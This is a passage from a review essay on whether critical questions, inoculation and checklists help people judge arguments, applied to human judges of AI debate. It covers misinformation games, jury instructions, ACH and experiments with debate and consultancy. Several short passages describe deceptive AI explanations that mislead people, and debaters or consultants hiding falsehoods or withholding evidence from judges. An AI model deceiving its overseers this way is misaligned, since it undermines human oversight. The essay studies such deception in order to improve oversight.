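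The second test did include both kinds of material, with six true and six false news stories. Students rated the accuracy of each story, and Hruschka and Appel subtracted the average rating of the false stories from that of the true ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the fallacy group scored 0.16 and the fake news group 0.18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fallacy group rated both true and false stories as slightly more accurate than the fake news group did. Every group had a lesson, so we can't tell whether the fallacy lesson increased trust or the fake news lesson reduced it.

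Students who did better on the fallacy test also tended to be better at telling true stories from false ones (correlation 0.37). Hruschka and Appel's statistical model suggests that learning about fallacies improved news judgments, and that the fake news lesson also improved them, but in another way, which cancelled out the difference. This is possible, but careful readers might do well on both tests for reasons unrelated to the lesson.

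A story can also be false without containing a fallacy. One item claimed that cancer is exceptionally rare in Israel, and knowing what a straw man is doesn't help a reader check that claim. Debate judges face the same difficulty when a debater reasons correctly from a false premise.

### Warning people in advance

Other psychologists train people with a method called inoculation. They warn people that someone may try to mislead them, then show them a weak example of the trick and refute it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. Older versions dealt with particular claims, but recent ones often explain a misleading technique that can appear in arguments on any subject.

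*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports two experiments on climate change with American adults. Participants estimated the percentage of climate scientists who publish research and agree that people are causing global warming. The actual figure is about 97% of those who publish. The first experiment, with 714 people, used a misleading news article that gave equal space to scientists who reject the consensus. Some participants first read how the tobacco industry had staged debates to make scientists seem divided.

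The second experiment had 392 participants, and its misleading text described a petition that more than 31,000 people had signed against the consensus. Signing required only a science degree, and over 99% of the signatories had no expertise in climate science. The warning explained the use of "fake experts" with an old cigarette advertisement that cited the support of 20,679 physicians. It mentioned similar tactics in debates about climate change, but not the petition. In effect, the warning taught participants to ask Walton's field question.

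| What participants read | Estimated agreement, false balance | Estimated agreement, fake experts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither warning nor misleading text | 68.9% | 54.5% |
| Misleading text only | 63.5% | 44.5% |
| Warning, then misleading text | 70.0% | 51.6% |
| Warning only | Not tested | 50.4% |
| The 97% figure, then misleading text | 86.1% | Not tested |

Both warnings appeared to cancel most or all of the damage, but in the fake experts experiment the average differences were not statistically reliable. That experiment showed more clearly that the petition mainly misled strong supporters of free markets, and that the warning protected them. They were the most inclined to welcome the petition's conclusion, so the result gives some hope that questions could help a judge with a strong prior opinion.

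People who read only the warning about fake experts gave estimates four percentage points lower than people who read nothing. With about 98 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance. The comparison still matters, because a warning that made people doubt genuine experts would lower their estimates even when nobody was trying to mislead them.

In the false balance experiment, giving people the 97% figure raised their estimates much more than explaining how false balance misleads. A debate judge often lacks the relevant fact, and an honest opponent who supplies it might help the judge more than any training in argument.

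### Short videos about manipulation

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five videos of about 90 seconds, each explaining one manipulation technique. In five experiments with 5,416 Americans, participants watched one of these videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, each randomly shown in either a manipulative version or a neutral one of similar content and length.

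The researchers measured the difference between each person's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. If a video had made people equally suspicious of both, this difference would not have changed. The table gives the improvement in standard deviations, first for recognising the technique and then for judging which posts were trustworthy.

| Technique | Recognising it | Judging trustworthiness |
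|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 |

All these gains were statistically significant except the effect of the scapegoating video on trustworthiness. The videos about false dichotomies and incoherence are the most relevant to critical questions, because these are faults in the reasoning itself. The results show that people can learn to recognise such a fault in a couple of minutes and then find it in posts on new subjects.

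The effects on trust were about a third to a half as large as those on recognition. Some people presumably recognised a false dichotomy and trusted the post anyway, which may be reasonable, since a badly argued post can still be true. A debate judge must both recognise a flaw and decide how much it should affect the verdict.

The test was also easier than judging a debate. Participants had just watched a video about one technique, and the rating form asked whether each post used it. Judges would have to watch for many faults at once, without knowing whether any were present.

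Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers saw a single manipulative headline and chose which technique it used from four options. Across 22,632 responses from viewers and a comparison group, the videos improved recognition by about 5%. The effect was statistically reliable but just below the size that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest of interest. Every headline was manipulative, so the test did not measure whether the videos also made viewers more likely to see manipulation in ordinary headlines.

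### Do the games teach discrimination or distrust?

Bad News is an online game that introduces players to six techniques for spreading misinformation. Several studies found that people who had played it rated false news as less reliable. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, objected that this could happen without players getting any better at telling true news from false. They reanalysed the ratings of both true and false news from five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game.

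They measured discrimination by the area under the curve. To measure response bias, a general tendency to answer "true" or "false", they used an index called B″D. It combines the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*, here the shares of true and false news that people accept:

B″D = [(1 − *H*)(1 − *F*) − *HF*] / [(1 − *H*)(1 − *F*) + *HF*]

B″D runs from −1 for someone who accepts every argument to 1 for someone who rejects every argument. The imaginary reader who accepted 80% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones would score −0.71. The suspicion course lowered these rates to 60% and 40%, which would raise the score to 0. The reasoning course kept acceptance of sound arguments at 80% and lowered acceptance of unsound ones to 30%. This would also raise the score, to −0.26, because the reader rejects more arguments overall. A higher B″D is therefore not a bad sign by itself, but it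 suggests general distrust when discrimination has not improved.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that combination. In one experiment, people who rated a set of headlines after playing Bad News had an average B″D of 0.36, compared with 0.21 for people who rated the same set before playing. The area under the curve was 0.78 after playing and 0.75 before, a difference that could be due to chance. With another set, which people found easier, playing had no reliable effect on either measure. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggest that the game is more likely to make people suspicious when headlines are ambiguous. Many claims in an AI debate would be ambiguous to a judge who knows little about the subject.

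Earlier researchers could miss this if they analyzed only the ratings of false headlines. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, for example, asked people to rate 18 false headlines and three true ones, but left the true ones out of their main analysis. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed the data with the true headlines included, they found no improvement in players' ability to tell true headlines from false ones in either of the two experiments they examined. In one experiment, players were still more inclined to call headlines false 13 weeks after the game. In the other, they were more inclined to do so right after the game but not nine weeks later.

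In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) then reported new data from four teams of psychology students in Canada, who repeated an earlier experiment using more true tweets. The 353 participants rated tweets before and after playing either Bad News or Tetris. Among those who played Bad News, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51. The game did not improve players' ability to tell true tweets from false ones, and the data favoured no effect over an effect by about eight to one. One of the four teams found a slightly larger fall for false tweets than for true ones.

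Each participant in this experiment saw 24 false tweets and eight true ones, so being more suspicious would have improved accuracy. Rejecting an extra ten percentage points of each kind would have corrected 2.4 judgments on average and spoiled 0.8. A test that contains mostly bad arguments can therefore make a suspicious judge look skilled, even if every answer counts toward the score.

Practice alone may not make people better at telling true claims from false ones. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke tested practice at classifying news with feedback, with and without a game, and found very strong evidence that the conditions did not differ in how well people told true news from false.

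The main reply is *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which covers 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and also separates discrimination from response bias. Simchon and colleagues found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination, and concluded that inoculation does this "without inducing response bias" (quoted by Stafford in *Helping people spot misinformation*). Stafford calls the result a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis.

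The larger analysis makes it hard to argue that inoculation generally produces only distrust. It includes far more people, so it is more likely to detect small improvements, and it covers videos as well as games. Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden co-wrote it and also helped to develop or test the videos in Roozenbeek and colleagues' study, so an analysis by researchers outside the dispute would be valuable. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a review of such games, still describes disagreement among researchers about whether they improve discernment or increase scepticism.

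Training can improve judgment on average across many experiments and still fail in some of them. Graham and colleagues' participants became more doubtful of true and false tweets by nearly the same amount, and a new course for debate judges could make them similarly more doubtful of both valid and invalid arguments.

Critical questions might cause less distrust than lessons in manipulation, because a question can have a satisfactory answer, whereas labeling something a trick invites people to reject it. Researchers could test this by teaching one group the names of fallacies and another the matching questions, then asking both groups to judge sound and unsound arguments of the same types. They could test both groups again with debaters who can reply, to see whether the group taught the questions accepts good answers and rejects evasive ones.

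### Explanations framed as questions

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested whether an AI system helps people spot flawed arguments more by explaining the flaw or by asking a question that leads them to it. Participants read short statements about divisive social issues and judged whether the reasoning was logically valid. Some had no help, some read an AI explanation, and others read the relevant information as a question. The group given questions recognised flawed reasoning better than either other group.

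This is close to giving a judge a critical question at the right moment, and it suggests a question can work better than an explanation because it makes people think the argument through. But the AI in the experiment was always right about whether the reasoning was valid, so its questions always guided people toward the right answer. Judges with a general list have to find the relevant question themselves. In a debate, an honest opponent could ask it for them, but a dishonest one could ask an equally pointed question about a sound argument.

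In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation* (2024), Danry and colleagues had participants judge news headlines with the help of an AI that labeled each headline true or false and gave a reason. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, and they increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong label alone did.

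People found a deceptive explanation less credible when its reason did not logically support its verdict. Asking whether the reason supports the verdict could protect a judge from some deceptive explanations. A debater that learned from judges who ask this would have an incentive to make its reasoning valid and put the falsehood in a premise, where the judge would need outside evidence to find it.

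## Question lists given to jurors, judges and intelligence analysts

Courts and intelligence agencies already give people a fixed list of factors or steps for weighing rival accounts of what happened. People get this guidance as they decide, whereas the students in Hruschka and Appel's experiment had to remember a lesson for a week. Jurors are the most similar to debate judges. Most have no special training, and they hear two opposing sides without being able to check for themselves who is right.

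### New Jersey's eyewitness instruction

Jurors tend to trust eyewitnesses more than they should. In 2012 the New Jersey courts introduced a long instruction for trial judges to read aloud. The judge explains that memory does not work like a video recording and that a confident witness can be wrong, then goes through factors for jurors to consider. Some are about the crime, such as the lighting, the witness's distance and whether there was a weapon. Others are about the police lineup, including whether the officer running it knew who the suspect was. These factors work much like critical questions for an argument that relies on a witness's word.

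*The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) tested the instruction on 335 people recruited online. Each watched a roughly 35-minute video of a trial for robbery and murder. The case depended on a witness who had picked the defendant from a set of photographs.

In the strong version, the officer did not know which photograph showed the suspect, warned the witness that the culprit might not be in any of the photographs, and showed eight. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, gave no warning, asked leading questions, showed five photographs and then confirmed the witness's choice. The trial judge read either the New Jersey instruction or a shorter one, based on Florida's, that contained general questions such as whether the witness seemed to have an accurate memory.

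With the Florida instruction, 23% of jurors convicted on the weak identification and 26% on the strong one, compared with 9% and 12% with the New Jersey instruction. Papailiou and colleagues concluded that the New Jersey instruction had made jurors more sceptical but no more sensitive to the quality of the evidence.

The jurors had heard what they needed to tell the two versions apart. For example, the New Jersey instruction says a lineup should include at least six people or photographs, and the weak lineup had five. Jurors rated their understanding of the instructions at about 5.5 out of 6, and those who heard the New Jersey instruction were about as confident in their verdicts as the others. Asking debate judges whether a list was clear would therefore reveal little about whether it helped them. But each version of the trial had fewer than 90 jurors, so the experiment could have missed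 a small improvement.

In a later experiment, reported in *Henderson Instructions* (named after the court case that led to the New Jersey reform), 468 adults eligible for jury service watched a simulated trial. The researchers varied the conditions in which the witness saw the crime and how the police ran the identification. The instructions changed what jurors thought of the identification, but this change was not reflected in their verdicts, and the overall effect was again scepticism.

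Papailiou and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. Greene tested the Telfaire instruction, a shorter list of factors that American courts have used since the 1970s. Pawlenko and colleagues showed 293 students a 24-slide presentation about eyewitness evidence before they read about a murder trial. The table gives the conviction rates and the d′ they imply if a conviction on a strong identification counts as a hit and a conviction on a weak identification counts as a false alarm.

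| Experiment | Guidance | Convicted, weak identification | Convicted, strong identification | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene | None | 3% | 41% | 1.7 |
| Greene | Telfaire instruction | 3% | 7% | 0.4 |
| Papailiou and colleagues | Florida instruction | 23% | 26% | 0.1 |
| Papailiou and colleagues | New Jersey instruction | 9% | 12% | 0.2 |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | Standard instructions | About 30% | About 30% | About 0 |
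| Pawlenko and colleagues | Slides | 16% | 55% | 1.1 |

Greene's jurors could already tell strong identifications from weak ones, and the instruction mostly removed that ability. Very few of them convicted on a weak identification, so those two values of d′ are rough. The slides led students to convict less often on weak evidence and more often on strong evidence, which is the effect a list for debate judges would need to have. People can therefore be taught to use such factors, at least when they are students reading a short written case.

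### Why the jurors became suspicious

Papailiou and colleagues consider the possibility that jurors did not know what thresholds to apply. The jurors heard that high levels of stress can impair a witness's memory, but not how high. This can only be part of the explanation, because many differences between the two lineups were clear-cut. The length of the New Jersey instruction may also have mattered. It took about 15 minutes to read, compared with about five for the Florida one, so jurors given the New Jersey instruction heard far more about how witnesses make mistakes.

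Jurors may also have taken the instruction as a hint. If a trial judge talks for a quarter of an hour about the faults of eyewitnesses, jurors could reasonably suppose that the witness in their case is unreliable. Papailiou and colleagues cite research by Cutler and others in which experts testifying in an adversarial setting made jurors better at judging eyewitness evidence, but an expert appointed by the court only made them more sceptical. Perhaps people examine a partisan's claims more carefully and accept what a neutral authority seems to imply. The students who saw Pawlenko's slides had no reason to read them as a hint, because they were shown the slides before the case, apparently by the researchers.

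If this explanation is right, a debate judge who receives an official list of ways that arguments fail might conclude that the arguments in the debate are bad. A question from the list might help more if the opposing debater asked it. An official list could also describe what a satisfactory answer looks like, since the New Jersey instruction mostly describes problems.

Papailiou and colleagues suggest letting the trial judge leave out the warning about lineups when the police have followed good practice. If only the jurors who saw the weak identification in their experiment had heard the New Jersey instruction, conviction rates would have been 9% for the weak version and 26% for the strong one, a d′ of about 0.7. But this approach relies on the trial judge to tell good evidence from bad. AI debate usually has no neutral person who knows enough to do this, and the opposing debater would have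 an incentive to request the warning every time.

*An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* gives three conditions for cross-examination to protect against mistaken witnesses. The lawyer must know which factors matter, jurors must know enough to see why the lawyer is asking about them, and jurors must be able to apply the answers to the case. Lawyers often don't meet the first condition, but a strong AI debater probably would. A list of questions can help a debate judge meet the second. The New Jersey jurors seem not to have met the third.

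Helm (2021), in *Evaluating witness testimony*, makes a similar distinction, arguing that the directions jurors currently receive are likely to fall short both in changing what they know about memory and in helping them use that knowledge in a particular case. She drew up criteria for better directions, designed a training direction to meet them, and tested it in a mock-jury study with 411 people. The Evidence Based Justice Lab, a research group at the University of Exeter, cites her research as evidence that people assessing an identification often fail to draw on relevant knowledge. A course for debate judges would therefore need practice on whole cases as well as an explanation of the questions.

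A juror with a reasonable doubt must acquit, so general distrust always favours the defendant. Some people would accept this to avoid convicting the innocent, but a debate judge who is unsure has no default verdict. The New Jersey instruction also covers only one type of evidence, which in this trial came from the prosecution. A list of questions about experts would be just as one-sided in a debate where only one debater cited an expert.

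### Professional judges and checklists

Legal training and years of deciding cases do not prevent intuitive mistakes. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) gave trial judges at a Florida conference three short puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but 69% of the 252 judges who answered all three puzzles said 10 cents. Their average score was 1.23 out of 3, about the same as students at selective universities.

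Judges who gave the wrong answer, 10 cents, expected on average that 91% of their colleagues would get the puzzle right. Those who gave the correct answer expected only 65%. So the judges who most needed to check their answer were the least aware that the puzzle was hard. If debate judges used a list of questions only when they felt unsure, they would probably skip it when a misleading argument had convinced them most.

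The same kind of error appeared in legal problems. In one, a barrel falls from a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 negligently, and 90% of those fall, compared with 1% of properly secured barrels. Out of 100,000 barrels, 90 would fall because of negligence and 999 despite proper care, so the chance that negligence caused the fall is only 8.3%, though most people think it is the likely cause. About 40% of the federal magistrate judges given the problem chose the correct range, 0 to 25%, and about as many put the chance above 75%.

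In another experiment, Guthrie and colleagues asked judges how much to award a man who had lost an arm in a road accident. Judges who learned that his lawyer had demanded $10 million at a settlement conference awarded an average of $2.21 million, while those who heard no figure awarded an average of $808,000. This effect is called anchoring. Asking a debater where a striking number came from might not undo it, since judges in a related experiment were swayed by a figure in a legal motion even though nearly all of them rejected the motion.

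Judges did resist hindsight bias when ruling on police searches. Some had to decide whether the police had sufficient grounds to search a car, and others whether to admit evidence from a search that had already turned up drugs and a murder weapon. The two groups sided with the police at similar rates, 24% and 28% respectively. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the detailed legal rules on searches led judges to reason step by step. If so, lists of questions might also help, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result and did not test it by giving the rules to only some judges.

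They then recommend scripts, checklists and multi-factor tests, some of which courts already use. Their evidence that such aids reduce errors comes from hospitals. When doctors used a computer system that reminded them of diagnoses they might have missed, the share of unsafe diagnostic work-ups fell from 45.2% to 32.7%. Such reminders correct omissions, and the untrained people in Šorm's interviews also rarely thought about what an argument had left out. But doctors have the training to judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits, and they don't face an opponent who can adapt to the checklist, as a judge in an AI debate might.

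Guthrie and colleagues recognise that the factors in legal checklists can overlap, that weighing them can itself require intuition, and that judges sometimes take a shortcut by basing their decision on just a few. Ten years later, *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) still described judges as relying heavily on intuition.

Another of their 2007 proposals was to give judges more feedback, such as whether defendants they had released on bail came back for trial. Courts seldom learn for certain whether a verdict was correct, but researchers could train debate judges on questions with known answers and tell them the correct answer after each debate. The judges would then see when a list of questions had led them to reject a sound argument.

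### Scoring evidence against every hypothesis

Intelligence analysts also choose between rival explanations when they cannot look up which one is true. Many learn the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA devised to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and asks in each cell whether the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis. The analyst then sets aside evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

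Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to two groups. One group had half a day of training in ACH and used it on a test problem. The other group worked on the same problem using whatever method they liked. The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, from 12 facts about him. They knew how common each fact was in each tribe and how large the tribes were, so the best answer could be calculated.

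| What analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The training made analysts more thorough but not more accurate. They paid more attention to the information the table required and less to the sizes of the tribes, which it did not include. A list of critical questions could likewise lead debate judges to neglect what it leaves out if they treated it as complete. Only five of the 25 analysts followed the procedure's rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. Most of the others added up the evidence on both sides, which arguably makes better use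 of the information.

Dhami and colleagues tested so few analysts that they could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. A second analysis of the same experiment, *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), found no sign of one. The probabilities that the ACH group gave for each tribe were less coherent and slightly less accurate.

Real intelligence is vaguer than this, so *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used less precise evidence. In the experiment, 227 Canadian graduates judged whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist, based on reports from informants of varying reliability and statements that something was "likely". There was no correct answer, so the researchers measured coherence, for example whether the probabilities of the two explanations added up to 100%.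 People using ACH did no better than people using no special method.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which ACH users counted two pieces of evidence separately even though one always accompanied the other. A debater could exploit this by presenting the same fact in several forms. A judge who went through the arguments one at a time might accept each one and count the fact several times.

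ACH showed no clearer benefit in legal reasoning. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students either an introduction to ACH or general information about biases, then presented a criminal case with a main suspect. Both groups mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect, and they rated his guilt about equally. Neither group showed much confirmation bias, so ACH had little to correct. Only about a third of the students who learned ACH said they had used its table.

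The most favourable result is from a study by Lehner and others, described by Dhami and colleagues, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in those with experience. Debate judges would also mostly be inexperienced. But the study had only 24 participants, and the experienced ones had less bias to begin with.

### Adding critical questions to the table

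ACH requires analysts to decide whether evidence fits a hypothesis but gives them little help in questioning the evidence. Murukannaiah, Kalia and colleagues added Walton's schemes and critical questions to ACH in *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Argumentation-Based Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Their example is a city that can afford to improve security on its trains or at its hotels, but not both. American intelligence suspects an attack on trains, British intelligence suspects an attack on hotels, and the trains have a new security system. In a standard ACH table, two of these items count against protecting the trains and one counts against protecting the hotels, so the analyst chooses the hotels.

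The critical questions for expert opinion prompt the analyst to ask whether the American agency is credible and has evidence. The analyst learns that the agency has helped stop earlier attacks and has shared the messages it intercepted. The analyst also asks about the security system and learns that terrorists attacked another railway with the same system. The analyst now chooses the trains.

Murukannaiah and colleagues gave a longer version of this problem to 20 students, ten with each method. The students with the critical questions spent more time, searched the database of evidence more, and stated more of their assumptions. They also agreed more with each other. Seven of the ten ranked trains first, while the students using ordinary ACH split evenly between trains and airports. The two groups used different software and different ways of scoring, so the questions may not explain all of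 these differences.

The problem had no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether the questions improved anyone's judgment. Agreement among judges would be a poor substitute for accuracy in a debate, because a skilled debater could lead every judge to the same wrong answer. Unlike most debate judges, the students could search a database, and nobody was trying to mislead them while they searched.

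## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

Since OpenAI's physics debates in 2019, other researchers have tested debate with human judges, and in several experiments the judges could ask the debaters their own questions. Nobody taught these judges critical questions, so the results don't measure the effect of giving judges a list of them. But the experiments are the best evidence of how well people judge debates without a list, what mistakes they make, and whether asking their own questions helps.

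### Short debates about a story

Two experiments in 2022 used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

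The 194 judges worked online, could not question the writers, and had 90 seconds to look at the story. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, and the story with the quotations and the arguments. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments.

One question was what showed the humility of Si, a space pilot. The writer defending the right answer quoted a passage about Si's surprise when a woman in a bar recognised him. The other writer quoted a passage in which Si would have preferred something more useful than the gold watch he received. Both writers quoted real passages and reasoned plausibly from them, so a judge who tested each argument separately would have found little wrong with either.

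In a later survey, a quarter of the judges said they had mistrusted the arguments. Mistrust did not correlate with accuracy, which is what one would expect if these judges doubted good and bad arguments alike.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments didn't help because neither writer responded to the other. A follow-up paper, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about equally well with and without the arguments. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who could skim the story had little reason to rely on the debaters, and that debaters who face only one reply are under less pressure to be truthful.

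### Debates about a story the judge cannot see

In Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiments, judges who had not read the story could question the debaters every round. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates also ended sooner, after an average of 2.7 rounds, while consultancies averaged 4.

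Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, judges' accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 defended false answers so badly that judges were right more often with a dishonest AI consultant than with an honest one. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the two GPT-4 accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest.

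*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer result with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model picked the most persuasive. Software marked which quotations were genuine. The 21 human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions about stories they could not see. The judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate test without any arguments, people scored 60%.

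Half of the debate conditions were static, so the judge read a finished transcript of three rounds. In the interactive version, the judge could comment between rounds, for example to ask for clarification or raise a particular doubt. Human judges were equally accurate in both versions. When GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and AI models judged the debates, accuracy went down.

This is the most direct evidence on whether a debate judge benefits from asking questions. The more likely reason for the lack of benefit is that the opposing debater had already raised most of the useful objections, and the remaining mistakes had causes that a judge's questions could not fix. A less likely reason is that the judges' 88% accuracy left little room for improvement, since people who could read the stories scored about 89% on similar questions. However, accuracy reached 95% to 98% when Khan and colleagues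 combined several judges' verdicts on the same question, so some improvement was possible.

### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Both teams read the debates that judges got wrong and recorded the causes. One mistake could have several causes, and the teams used slightly different categories.

| Cause of a wrong verdict in debate | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
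| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible |
| Honest debater did not respond properly to the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | Not listed |
| Rhetoric or style swayed the judge | 8% | Not listed |
| Judge made an invalid leap of logic | Not listed | 2% |

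A written list of questions might help a judge notice an argument they would otherwise overlook, but the possible gain is modest. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges got 12% of debates wrong, and oversights contributed to a quarter of those mistakes, so preventing every oversight would have raised accuracy by at most three percentage points. The same calculation for Michael and colleagues' debates gives a maximum of about six points.

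A list of critical questions would help less with the most common cause of judges' errors, which was that the honest debater did not quote a passage in the story that settled the question. A judge who has not read the story doesn't know that the passage exists. Judges rarely reasoned badly, although they might have done so more often if debaters had set out to exploit fallacies.

The main problem in consultancy was that judges could not get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This failure contributed to 52% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' consultancies and 74% in Khan and colleagues'. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but if the consultant produced none, they could not tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it.

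Khan and colleagues also varied what AI judges saw. The judges were least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. As in the first QuALITY experiment, explanations around the evidence seemed to make a wrong answer easier to defend. A judge might therefore gain more from asking a debater for another verifiable passage than for another explanation of the reasoning.

### Judges who already have an opinion

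Judges of the story debates rarely had a reason to prefer one answer at the start. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) instead tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people do have strong opinions. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o cited scientific sources in its arguments, and judges could ask questions during the three rounds. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

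| Judges' beliefs | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Overall, accuracy rose by 6.9 points with debate and fell by 1.3 with consultancy (the table rounds the percentages). Judges with mainstream beliefs and sceptics each gained about seven points from debate. Rahman and colleagues emphasise a 15.2-point benefit for mainstream judges, which is the gap between those judges' accuracy after debate and after consultancy. About half of that gap arises because consultancy made them less accurate. The corresponding gap for sceptics, 4.7 points, could be due to chance.

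Their counts for consultancy can also distinguish better discrimination from a general increase in trust. Before the conversation, judges agreed with 62% of the consultants who were about to defend a true answer and 39% of those about to defend a false one. Afterwards they agreed with 84% and 63%. These rates give a sensitivity index d′ of 0.58 before and 0.67 after, so judges became much more trusting but hardly any better at telling true answers from false ones.

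Judges could question the consultant but were still often misled. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge gave it up in half of the sessions. When the judge and the consultant shared a wrong answer, the judge found the right one in only 17 of 90 sessions. More suspicion could have offset the rise in trust, but on its own it would have left judges about as accurate as they were at the start.

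### Trusting the AI's answer

A judge may also have an opinion about the AI itself. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers in Britain to each answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always.

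Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This is close to giving a judge a list of things to ask, though there was no debate and the questions did not come from argumentation theory. Participants with the questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time.

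Doing research made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. This is an argument from lack of evidence, which Walton tests by asking how thorough the search has been. If someone new to surgery finds no contrary evidence in twenty minutes of searching, that is weak evidence that none exists.

The group with the research questions moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than the group without them, although both groups moved by similar amounts towards its wrong answers. This resembles misplaced distrust. The poor quality of the questions may partly explain it. For the answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Many would also have taken a long time to research.

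In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues tried something closer to a debate. Participants chatted with GPT-3.5, and half also read its arguments for each of the two answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants could have done at least as well on average by accepting its answers.

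Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing oversight methods with open consultancy, in which the AI defends the answer it considers best instead of one the researchers assigned. In ordinary consultancy experiments, the AI is wrong half the time, so a judge who always defers to it does badly. When the AI is usually right, a course in critical questions would have to help people reject its mistakes without making them reject too many of its correct answers.

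### Debates about science and technology

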